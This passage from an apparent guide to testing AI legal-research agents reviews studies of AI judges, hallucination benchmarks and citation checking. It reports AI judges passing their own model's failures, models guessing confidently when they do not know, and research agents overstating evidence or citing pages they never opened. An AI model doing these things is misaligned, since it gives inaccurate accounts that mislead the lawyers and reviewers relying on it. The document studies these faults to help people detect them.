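An answer's length seems to affect AI judges less than it used to. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between an answer's extra length and the verdict for any of the 21 judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) instead used pairs in which one answer was either padded with filler or cut short. Most of its five models favoured longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured shorter ones. All five usually recognised when the longer answer was really more complete. A firm could run a similar test by adding filler to some of its own memos and grading them again.

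Judges can also favour outputs from their own model or its relatives. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains commas or whether code passes a test. On the coding tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.8 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failures as those of unrelated models, and GPT-5 was 20 times as likely. GPT-5 was still the most accurate judge on those tests, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so the ratio concerns a small share of its verdicts. On the instruction-following tests, the bias was statistically significant for only two of the 12 judges.

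The effect can still change a ranking. On HealthBench, a test of medical chat with more subjective criteria, GPT-5 scored itself about 4.6 points out of 100 higher than a reference panel did, after adjusting for its general strictness. The effect also means that a judge's catch rate on another developer's agent may be higher than its catch rate on an agent from its own developer.

Asking about one criterion at a time, a common remedy for vague grading, does not remove self-preference. Pombal and colleagues found slightly more of it with this method than when judges saw the whole list, possibly because a narrow question makes a failure easier to excuse. Single criteria are still worth using because experts can label and correct each one separately. A panel of judges from five model families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

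### From one judge to several

When Artificial Analysis launched its legal benchmark in July 2026, it used a single Gemini 3.1 Pro judge that it had tested against a panel of other leading models. That test could show the judge's agreement with other models but not with lawyers. Version 1.1 uses GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 as judges. Artificial Analysis found minimal self-preference among them and averages their results to reduce any that remains.

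The hallucination check, however, uses GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Among the top 15 entries, every OpenAI model has between 0.03 and 0.09 material hallucinations per task, while every other developer's model has at least 0.36. OpenAI's models may hallucinate less, and Artificial Analysis compared several checkers before choosing this one. But the self-preference test it describes covered the rubric panel, not the hallucination checker, so it would be useful to repeat the check with another developer's model.

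How the verdicts are combined matters as much as the number of judges. The rubrics have a median of 55 criteria per task, and a single wrong "fail" is enough to reject a perfect memo. If a judge wrongly fails just 0.5% of the criteria a memo meets, and these mistakes are independent, it will reject about 24% of perfect memos (1 − 0.995⁵⁵). Averaging three such judges' task results still leaves the score about 24% too low. A majority vote on each criterion would remove nearly all of these mistakes if the judges made them independently. AA-Briefcase assigns each criterion to just one of its three rubric judges, which spreads any family bias but provides no second opinion.

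Vals AI averages the task pass rates of two judges, GPT 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but doesn't publish how often they disagree. Gemini 4 Argon's 27.08% on 120 tasks corresponds to 65 passes out of 240 verdicts. Since 65 is odd, the judges must have disagreed on at least one task. They could have agreed on 32 passes and split on one other task. The average would be the same if they had disagreed on 65 tasks, with only one judge passing each, though that is far-fetched.

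The version 1.1 update also changed how Vals AI calculates the share of criteria met. Previously, both judges had to pass a criterion, but now Vals AI averages their separate pass rates. As it acknowledges, the new figure is higher, even though the agents' work may be no better.

### How many opinions a panel provides

A panel works best when its members make different mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested how well nine models from seven families could judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, a task similar to checking a claim against its source. The adjustment for repeated runs of one request also applies to panels, so *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation *r* are worth about *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent votes. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes. Their majority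 was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

Kohli deliberately included many sentences that people disagree about and counted the majority view of 100 people as correct, so some of the answers counted as errors are debatable. But most of the correlation remained after accounting for how much people disagreed about each sentence.

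*SynthAVE* (2026) found something similar in the labelling of online shopping data. Judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within the same model family and 0.34 across families, and 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 independent votes. In this study, however, the panel did beat every individual judge. A panel may also be the safer choice for a firm without enough labelled memos to identify the best single judge.

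At a correlation of 0.34, three judges from different families would be worth about 1.8 independent votes. Suppose two judges each detect 60% of bad memos. If their misses are independent, 16% of bad memos get past both. That share rises to 24% if the misses have a correlation of 0.34, and to 29% at 0.53. These correlations come from other tasks, so a firm would have to measure its own.

### When an assurance ends the search

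A judge with the right documents may still fail to check them. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, October 2026) studied this problem in models that audit computer code for security flaws. The models received functions with a known flaw, repaired versions of those functions, and notes from an analysis tool. Some notes were true, while others wrongly listed a missing safety check as present or an existing check as missing. The models could refute the false notes by reading the code.

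The model deepseek-chat found 75% of the flawed functions when given true notes and 64% when given false assurances. False alarms raised its accuracy on repaired functions from 67% to 79%, apparently because they led it to look for the check, which it then found. In a follow-up with seven other models, false assurances significantly reduced detection in four, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the 11 model configurations tested.

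An inability to spot the false assurances only partly explains this. When Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat in a separate step to check each note against the code, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. But during the audit, it had often repeated the assurance as fact and moved on.

Telling the model to be sceptical didn't reliably help. Presenting the assurances as claims to verify raised detection from 64% to 82% in the first set of functions, but only from 38% to 45% in a new set, an increase that could be due to chance. Checking every note in a separate step, then showing the auditor which ones the code contradicted, worked better. On unseen code, this raised detection from 54% to 66% for deepseek-chat and from 78% to 84% for qwen-plus, though the qwen-plus increase could be due to chance.

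These experiments used short, isolated functions and mostly models with reasoning turned off, so the effect may be larger or smaller in legal memos. But a memo can contain the same kind of assurance, such as "No later amendment affects clause 12", and a judge that accepts it has no reason to search for an amendment. A separate step could extract that sentence and check it against the contract file before the judge grades the memo.

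### Giving the second model something new

Whether using a second model as a judge adds information depends largely on what it is given. Even judges from different developers can't make up for a failed search if they receive only the documents the agent retrieved. A judge that is also given the first judge's explanation may repeat the first judge's mistake, so the two should give their verdicts separately.

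A more useful second check would give the second model the complete contract file and ask it to list every document that changes clause 12, without showing it the memo or the first judge's verdict. The firm could then compare that list with the memo's sources. The second model might still misread the amendment, but it would have the document that the agent's search missed.

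## Testing whether a model guesses when it does not know

When an agent's search finds nothing, it can report that or make up a plausible answer. Its response depends partly on the underlying language model. To measure a model's tendency to guess, testers take away its documents and search tools, ask it factual questions and let it answer "I don't know".

### Hard questions and nowhere to look them up

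AA-Omniscience, a test by Artificial Analysis, checks whether a model guesses when it does not know the answer (Jackson, Keating et al., 2025). Its questions cover 42 topics in six domains: business; health; law; software engineering; humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. An AI agent writes the questions from authoritative sources and removes ambiguous ones. Trials on leading models help ensure that the questions are hard enough. Each question has one short, exact answer, such as a name or a date.

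The model is instructed to answer only if it is confident, because giving no answer is better than giving a wrong one. Another model then grades each reply. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The reply "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model replies that it would need to check a reliable source, the grader marks the reply "not attempted". OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes an earlier test with a similar category.

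If *c* answers are correct, *p* partially correct and *i* incorrect, and the model leaves *a* questions unattempted, the three measures are:

- accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- hallucination rate = *i* / (*i* + *p* + *a*)

The hallucination rate covers only the questions the model did not get fully right. It is the share of those questions on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of a partial answer or none.

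In October 2026 Artificial Analysis moved to version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. It removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, corrected faulty questions and added new ones. Most models score lower on the new version because the questions are harder, so results from the two versions aren't directly comparable.

### The most accurate model still guesses

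Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort leads the current table in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 79% of answers correct and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, so about 12% of its answers were wrong. Its hallucination rate, which is wrong answers as a share of all the questions it did not get right, is therefore about 57% (12 out of 21). Because both published figures are rounded, the rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

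Two Gemini 4 models, Carbon at medium effort and Argon at high effort, have hallucination rates of about 4%. Their exact accuracy is less clear, but *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) places Carbon among the models that answer at least 45% of questions correctly. Neither model's accuracy can be much above 65%, because its net score would then be in the top three, and those places are all held by Fable 5.2 at different effort settings.

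Voss also describes the 4.2% as a share of factual questions, which is the wrong denominator. If Carbon gets 45% right, its wrong answers are 4.2% of the other 55%, or 2.3% of all questions. Out of 1,000 questions, the comparison with Fable 5.2 looks like this:

| | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Carbon, if 45% correct | Gemini 4 Carbon, if 65% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 790 | 450 | 650 |
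| Incorrect | 120 | 23 | 15 |
| Partial or not attempted | 90 | 527 | 335 |
| Hallucination rate | 57% | 4% | 4% |
| Incorrect share of definite answers | 13% | 5% | 2% |

Fable 5.2 answers more questions correctly, but it guesses far more often when it doesn't know the answer. The last row is the most useful for a reviewer looking at a definite answer, because it gives the chance that the answer is wrong. Artificial Analysis doesn't list this figure among its three measures, but readers can calculate it from them.

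A model's hallucination rate can be a poor guide to how often its definite answers are wrong. In the first results, from November 2025, the rate was 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku and 81% for GPT-5 at high effort, yet about 58% of Haiku's definite answers were wrong, compared with 56% of GPT-5's. Haiku answered fewer questions wrongly (22% against 49%), but it also answered fewer correctly (16% against 39%). A reviewer therefore had no more reason to believe a definite answer from Haiku than one from GPT-5, although Haiku gave fewer than half as many.

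A model's hallucination rate can rise when the model improves. Suppose Fable 5.2 learned the answers to the 90 questions that it didn't attempt or only partly answered. It would have 880 correct answers and the same 120 wrong ones. Its net score would rise from 67 to 76, but its hallucination rate would rise to 100%, because all its remaining failures would be wrong answers. This affects Artificial Analysis' intelligence index, which gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the avoidance of hallucinations 5%. Together, these two components would add 8.8 points to the improved model's score, compared with 10.0 for the existing model.

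Averages across all six domains can also mislead a buyer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes launch results in which Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law, GPT-5.1 in business and Grok 4 in health, so a law firm should start with the results for law.

### Why ordinary scoring rewards a guess

Students who leave an exam question blank usually get no marks, so they do better by guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that language models face the same incentive. On most benchmarks, a correct answer scores one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. A guess with even a 1% chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know".

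OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives an example from SimpleQA:

| | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

Ranked by accuracy, o4-mini comes out slightly ahead, even though it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues also explain why models have gaps in their knowledge. A model can learn the patterns of spelling, but someone's birthday is an arbitrary fact that it can't work out from a pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the researchers expect a model that has had only its initial training to invent at least 20% of birthdays. Later training could teach the model to decline such questions, but developers who choose training methods that raise benchmark scores may teach it to guess instead.

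The arithmetic shows that benchmark scoring can reward guessing, but it is harder to show how much of today's guessing comes from benchmarks. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points to another possible cause. Developers often train models on human ratings, and people tend to prefer confident, fluent answers. That pressure would remain even if every benchmark changed its scoring.

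Recent results at least show that a developer can greatly reduce guessing. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Gemini 3 Pro got 54% of the questions right on the first version of AA-Omniscience but had a hallucination rate of 88%. The questions have since changed, so a precise comparison with Gemini 4 is impossible, but the change is unlikely to explain a fall from 88% to 4%. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of that model's higher overall score to fewer hallucinations.

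### Setting a price for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *k* points and "I don't know" earns 0. A model with probability *q* of being right can expect this score if it answers:

*q* − *k*(1 − *q*)

The result is above zero only if *q* is greater than *k* / (1 + *k*). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence level *t*, set *k* / (1 + *k*) equal to *t* and solve for *k*:

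*k* = *t* / (1 − *t*)

A penalty of 1 corresponds to a threshold of 50%, and a penalty of 9 corresponds to a threshold of 90%. For a 75% threshold, Kalai and colleagues list a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3.

The net score in AA-Omniscience uses a penalty of 1, so a model gains by answering when it is 51% sure. That seems a low bar for advice about a contract. Applying larger penalties to the same answers changes the ranking:

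| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Carbon, if 45% correct | Gemini 4 Carbon, if 65% correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 79 | 45 | 65 |
| 1 | 50% | 67 | 43 | 64 |
| 3 | 75% | 43 | 38 | 61 |
| 9 | 90% | −29 | 24 | 52 |

The larger penalties are somewhat unfair to Fable 5.2, which might have declined more questions if its instructions had mentioned them. Kalai and colleagues want testers to state the confidence threshold in the instructions and compare results at several thresholds. If the model's confidence is well calibrated, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should make it answer fewer questions, and at least 90% of the answers it still gives should be right.

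A firm could do this with its own questions, using a penalty that reflects how serious a mistake would be. The firm would also find out whether the agent follows an instruction to answer only when it is 90% sure. If it doesn't, adding that instruction to live requests won't give much protection.

### Asking again and comparing the meanings

All these scores require an answer key, and a live question doesn't have one. But a model that is guessing may give different answers if someone repeats the question. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

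Comparing the wording alone isn't enough, since "30 days" and "the supplier has thirty days" mean the same thing. In 2024 Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues published a method in *Nature* called semantic entropy, which groups the answers by meaning. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other. If a share *p*ⱼ of the answers falls into group *j*, a simple version of the measure is

*H* = −Σ *p*ⱼ log₂ *p*ⱼ

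Suppose a lawyer asks a model ten times how long the supplier has to object. If all ten answers mean 30 days, the entropy is zero. If six mean 30 days, two mean 60 days and two mean there is no time limit, the entropy is about 1.37. If a model gives three different birthdays in three attempts, the entropy is 1.58, the highest possible for three answers. The lawyer would still have to choose the entropy above which to distrust an answer, ideally by testing the method on questions with known answers.

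Semantic entropy detects inconsistency, so it misses errors that an agent makes consistently. An agent that has only clause 12 of the steel contract might wrongly conclude ten times out of ten that the seller doesn't need consent, and the entropy would be zero. Taking the most common answer doesn't solve this. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 each time, but there is only one.

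The repeated runs also cost money, especially when each involves a long search. It is cheaper to extract the memo's most important factual claims and repeat only the questions about them.

### Signals before the first word

Later methods test for uncertainty inside the model before it writes anything. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied ten small models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. A language model scores every possible next word or word fragment. The study compared the highest score among those that would begin an answer with the highest score among those that would begin a phrase such as "I don't know".

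For a random pair of questions, one answerable and one not, that difference leaned further towards answering on the answerable question about 81% of the time. But the models still favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, with a range from 11% to 41%. Parts of the network that promoted answering tended to act early, while those that promoted abstention acted later and were often too weak to reverse the decision.

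Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small extra network on the activity of these parts. The network improved decisions about whether to answer by 12.2 percentage points and cut unnecessary abstentions by a factor of 2.5. It also worked on models with 27 to 35 billion parameters. The method requires access to the model's internal activity, so a firm that uses a commercial model through an online service usually can't apply it.

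In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice medical questions. In some versions they added an option to abstain, and in others they removed facts needed to find the answer. The abstention option generally made the models less certain and more likely to abstain, and had a much larger effect than removing facts. Using larger models or more elaborate prompts helped little.

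The result supports giving an agent a clear place in its memo to list points it couldn't establish. It is also slightly worrying, because missing facts should be a much better reason for doubt than an extra answer option. The model may therefore be more cautious on some questions it could have answered correctly.

### When caution makes the advice useless

A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero. Its net score would also be zero, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025. The model that declined most often still attempted 42% of the questions. But a low hallucination rate can still come from a model with very little knowledge. The third-lowest rate on the current table, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model.

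If Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy is near 45%, it fully answers fewer than half of these questions. That may suit a lawyer who can easily look up the rest, but someone who needs an answer in an hour may prefer Fable 5.2 and accept the extra checking. It therefore makes sense to measure both how often a model guesses and how often it declines questions it could have answered.

Some tests reward abstention directly. In *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a model gives a short account of a person or thing and includes three requested facts. It earns up to three points for answering and one point for declining. A model that recognises the subject should therefore answer if it expects to get more than one fact right, which means an average confidence above about 33% per fact. This threshold is even lower than the one in AA-Omniscience.

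### Keeping the questions out of the training data

Once questions are public, a developer may train a model on them, deliberately or by accident. The model can then repeat the answers without getting any better at recognising what it doesn't know. Version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience dropped the 600 published questions but added a new public set. At its launch, Artificial Analysis compared public and private scores for 86 models and found an average difference of only 0.2 points.

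That comparison is mainly useful as a baseline, since developers had little time to train on the new public questions. If average public scores later rise above private ones, leakage is a likely explanation. The correlation between the two sets, 0.991 at launch, would be a less reliable sign of leakage because it could stay high if all the models gained about equally from the leaked questions.

Robertson and colleagues generate new questions from a knowledge graph, a database of facts and the links between them, instead of using a fixed list. This makes the test harder for a model to memorise, but it requires automatic grading of answers that haven't been seen before. Their grading steps agreed with human judgments 79% and 88% of the time, so some of the measured hallucinations will be grading mistakes.

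### What changes when the agent can search

These tests don't measure an advisory agent's error rate. Artificial Analysis selects difficult questions and withholds every source, while an agent can look things up. A 57% hallucination rate doesn't mean that 57% of the statements in a memo are false. For a private contract, the model's memory is almost irrelevant because it has probably never seen the text, so it should answer "I don't know" to any question about a clause until it opens the file.

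Knowledge still affects how well an agent searches. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a question about "MCP", which in AI software usually means Model Context Protocol. A model that doesn't know the term might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and get irrelevant results. Kalai and colleagues also point out that there is still an incentive to guess if a test gives no credit for admitting that a search failed.

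A closer test would give the agent a contract file with something missing. Nguyen and colleagues similarly used questions that require several documents, one of which was absent. For the steel contract, a firm could remove the amendment but leave in a letter that mentions it, because the agent would otherwise have no way of knowing that the amendment exists. A good memo would report that the amendment is missing and leave the question of consent open.

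The firm should also run the test with the complete file, because an agent that always reports a missing document would pass the first version. To check whether the agent accurately describes the documents it finds, the firm needs to compare the agent's report with its sources, since neither version tests this.

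## Testing whether an agent's report matches its sources

A citation in an agent's report identifies a source but doesn't show that the source supports the claim. To find that out, a person or a program has to open each source and compare it with the claim that cites it.

### From a report to a list of checks

The first step is to split the report into claims. "Clause 12 requires consent, and the supplier has 30 days to object" contains two, and a single verdict on the sentence would hide the fact that only the first is true. The checker then pairs each claim with its citation, fetches the source and answers three questions:

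1. Does the link work?
2. Is the page about the same subject as the claim?
3. Does the page support the claim?

A simple program can answer the first question, but the other two need a person or an AI judge. If a paywall blocks the page, the checker should record the claim as unchecked, since a paywall isn't evidence against it.

The third question often needs more than a yes-or-no answer. *GANDR* (2026), which describes a checker for legal answers, uses the labels supported, partial, unsupported and miscited. Splitting can also introduce errors. If the program drops the claim about the 30 days, for example, nobody will check it. Two law-trained annotators tested *GANDR*'s checker, but they labelled claims that the program had already split, so their test could not detect dropped claims.

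Long reports can contain hundreds of claims. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) verifies only those that could affect the overall judgment, checking the cited page first and then running a limited search if necessary. For the steel memo, that would mean checking first whether the seller needs consent and checking the supplier's address last.

### Citation recall and citation precision

Citation recall is the share of claims that their cited sources together fully support, not counting sentences that need no citation. Citation precision is the share of citations that at least partly support their claim. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) traces both measures to ALCE, a 2023 benchmark, although later studies differ in the details.

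Here is how they apply to a short version of the steel memo:

| Claim | Sources cited | What the sources show | Fully supported? | Useful citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Clause 12 requires the supplier's consent to an assignment." | Clause 12 | Consent is necessary | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| "An amendment removes the exception where the buyer competes with the supplier." | Amendment, price list | The amendment removes it; the price list is irrelevant | Yes | 1 of 2 |
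| "The buyer competes with the supplier." | Buyer's annual report, supply contract | The buyer makes steel; the supplier sells steel | Yes, together | 2 of 2 |
| "The supplier has 30 days to object." | Clause 12 | No time limit | No | 0 of 1 |
| "The contract runs until 2031." | None | – | No | – |
| "The supplier has refused consent twice before." | Letter | One refusal | In part | 1 of 1 |

The sources fully support three of the six claims, so citation recall is 50%. Five of the seven citations are useful, so citation precision is 71%.

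Testers need to measure both citation recall and citation precision, because an agent could raise one while lowering the other. For example, citing the entire contract file after every sentence could raise recall but would sharply lower precision. Citing only the most obvious claims could raise precision, but recall would fall.

Neither measure penalises omissions. If the agent deleted the last three claims, its recall would rise to 100%, and it would stay there if the agent also left out the amendment. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) instead uses "citation recall" to mean the share of necessary sources that the agent cites. In its tests, showing a small model more of each source raised the share of cited claims that were supported from 45% to 58%, but the model still cited only about 40% of the sources it needed.

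### Sources and software that do not exist

Programming advice is convenient for testing whether models invent references, because public registries list the software packages that exist. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, collected almost 200,000 answers from five models to requests for Python and JavaScript code and checked the packages they mentioned against the live registries. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions were of packages that did not exist.

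In the original study, which tested models from 2023 and 2024, the average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The only open-weight model in the new test had a rate of 4.8%, so open models may have caught up. But the best commercial model in the original study already had a rate of 3.6%, the same as the best model in 2026.

Invented package names are a security risk because an attacker can register one and fill the package with malware. All five models invented the same 104 names. Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, at least one of them with malware. Once a name is registered, it passes a test of whether the package exists.

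Earlier versions of Churilov's paper reported package hallucination rates of 4.6% to 6.1%. They used outdated package lists and often counted correct import statements as invented packages, because a package can have one name in the registry and another in the code. Correcting such mistakes lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. Testers should therefore inspect some of the apparent hallucinations by hand before publishing a rate.

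Restricting an agent to a fixed collection of sources can prevent invented references, but it does not ensure that the agent's claims are accurate. In *BizSage*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a business research system built on more than 130,000 papers. They found no invented citations in its output, but an AI judge gave it average scores between 2.95 and 4.36 out of 5 for grounding, which measures how reliable the citations are.

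### Legal research tools in 2024

*Hallucination-Free?* tested three commercial legal research tools on 202 questions in the spring of 2024. The researchers published the questions in advance so that they couldn't pick them to suit the results. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%.

An answer failed if it contained even one false or misgrounded claim, so longer answers had more chances to fail. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI, which may partly explain Westlaw's higher failure rate.

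Ask Practical Law AI gave hallucinated answers to 17% of the questions, almost as many as the 19% it answered accurately. Its answers to more than 60% were incomplete, so the hallucination rate alone makes the tool look better than it is.

Many of the errors involved real and relevant cases. Westlaw's tool stated the opposite of what the Supreme Court had held in one case, and elsewhere presented a defendant's failed argument as the court's ruling. A reviewer who checked only the link and the subject of the case would have missed both errors.

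General search tools had a similar problem. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes a 2023 audit of AI search engines in which the cited sources fully supported only about half of the engines' sentences.

### Working links and unsupported claims

In May 2026 Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models on 130 research questions. Each model searched the web and wrote a report with links. A program paired the sentences with their links and fetched the pages, and an AI judge assessed relevance and support. A claim failed the support test if the page contradicted it, didn't mention it or left it uncertain. The results for eight of the models were:

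| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B (open) | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

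For the 11 frontier models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. So a lawyer who clicks a link and finds a relevant page has learned little about whether the claim is true. The three open models produced a report with valid citations in only 17% to 40% of their attempts.

Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls, such as searches, two of the models could make. The share of claims with support fell as the limit rose:

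| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 100 | 37% | 59% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

At least 92% of links worked and 92% of pages were relevant at every limit. Onweller and colleagues think the models had more material than they could combine accurately. But GPT-5.4's support fell by 33 points between 2 and 10 calls and hardly changed between 50 and 100, so the amount of material may not be the whole explanation.

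### How much the counting rules matter

The same memo can score very differently under different scoring rules. Onweller and colleagues' judge compared each claim with one source at a time. In the steel memo, the claim that the buyer competes with the supplier needs two documents to support it, so it could fail against each one. Their program also applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, so it would check the 2031 expiry date against the letter about refused consent and find no support. Under these rules, only two of the memo's eight pairs of claim and source might pass, or 25%, which is half the memo's citation recall.

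The rules could also affect the test with more tool calls. An agent that finds more sources may write more sentences that combine them, and the judge would fail those sentences even when the sources together support them.

The relevance judge received only 5,000 characters of each page, or roughly 800 words. Onweller and colleagues mention this limit only for the relevance test. If the support test used the same shortened text, it would have marked claims as unsupported when they rest on passages further down the page.

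AI judges also make mistakes at this task. Onweller and colleagues calibrated theirs by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand. *GANDR* compared its checker with two annotators on 148 legal claims. About 80% of the claims the checker flagged deserved attention, and it caught 87.5% of all the claims that deserved attention. For every 100 flags, that means about 20 false alarms and 11 missed problems. These errors partly cancel out in an overall rate, but a lawyer could still rely on one of the missed claims.

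The samples may be smaller than the figure of 130 questions suggests. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced a report with valid citations 83.3% of the time, which matches 25 out of 30 but no whole number out of 130. In the tool-call test, Claude Opus 4.6's three rates at 50 calls match 48, 48 and 30 out of 49 citations. Larger samples could give the same percentages, but if there were only 49 citations, the margin of error on Opus's 61% support rate would be about 14 percentage points.

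The large gap between relevance and support is probably real, because it appears for every model and *Hallucination-Free?* found the same kind of error by hand. The exact levels of each are much less certain.

### Citing pages without opening them

Newer models have since replaced most of those that Onweller and colleagues tested. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (October 2026), Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett tested seven more recent systems for a subtler fault. They call a conclusion "smoothed" if the cited documents support part of it but the conclusion is stronger or broader than the evidence allows.

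For each main conclusion, one AI agent searched the cited documents for supporting passages and another searched for passages that limited or contradicted it. A judge then scored the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5, with 3 or more counting as materially misleading. Across four sets of questions, 25% to 27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions scored 3 or more, compared with 45% to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Less than 2% of each system's conclusions scored 5, the score that includes pure hallucinations.

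These figures can't show whether support has improved since May, because they measure a different fault and cover only the main conclusions. They may also be too high, because a person who graded a sample of 73 conclusions agreed with only 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more.

One cause of smoothing is that agents often don't read what they cite. On one set of 65 questions, GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For about two-thirds of its reports, each model opened no pages at all. Luna worked almost entirely from search snippets, which rarely include a study's limitations.

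Singha Roy and colleagues then gave both models the full documents and told them to match their conclusions to the evidence. The share of materially misleading conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Neither change alone lowered the share nearly as much.

An organisation that logs its agent's work can check whether the agent opened each page it cites. This check requires no AI judge, and a cited page that the agent never opened is a good place for a reviewer to start.

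### Tracing an error to the component that made it

Many research agents are several models working in sequence. A searcher summarises web pages, a researcher turns the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator writes the final report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces errors through three open-source systems of this kind.

They began with a faulty sentence in the final report and compared it with the notes the orchestrator had received. If the notes supported the sentence and the orchestrator had kept the right citations, they moved back a step and repeated the comparison. They sorted the errors into four types:

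- **Hallucination:** the component's input doesn't fully support the claim.
- **Uncited input:** the claim depends on a note that had no citation.
- **Uncited output:** the note had a citation, but the component dropped it.
- **Insufficient citations:** the component kept only some of the citations the claim needs.

Citation recall on 20 research questions was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the identification numbers of internal notes instead of the original sources, which is much easier to fix than hallucination. TrajectoryKit, which uses a smaller model, often attached invented statistics to real sources. Its reports still scored about as well as MS-Agent's on a general measure of quality, so a good quality score doesn't show that the citations are sound.

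In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final report started with the orchestrator, although the researcher made mistakes in 71% of its sampled sentences and the orchestrator in only 31%. Many of the researcher's mistakes may never have reached the final report. The method also tends to attribute errors to the orchestrator, because it starts there and stops at the first error. It would not count a different mistake that the researcher had already made in the same claim.

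Hirsch and colleagues tried two fixes on AI-Q. One gave the orchestrator excerpts from the original pages instead of the researcher's notes, and the other told it not to use information without a citation. Each raised citation recall from 64.5% to about 70%, but the standard errors were 3 to 4 points, so this gain could be due to chance. Precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1% with the excerpts and to 91.0% with the instruction. Both fixes are easy enough to try anyway, and neither noticeably changed the quality of the reports.

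### Requests that the file cannot answer

To find out whether an agent admits what it couldn't do, testers can give it a request with a known defect. Checking citations doesn't show this.

One such test is to remove the steel amendment from the agent's files. In a good memo, the agent reports that the amendment is missing and explains which conclusions depend on it.

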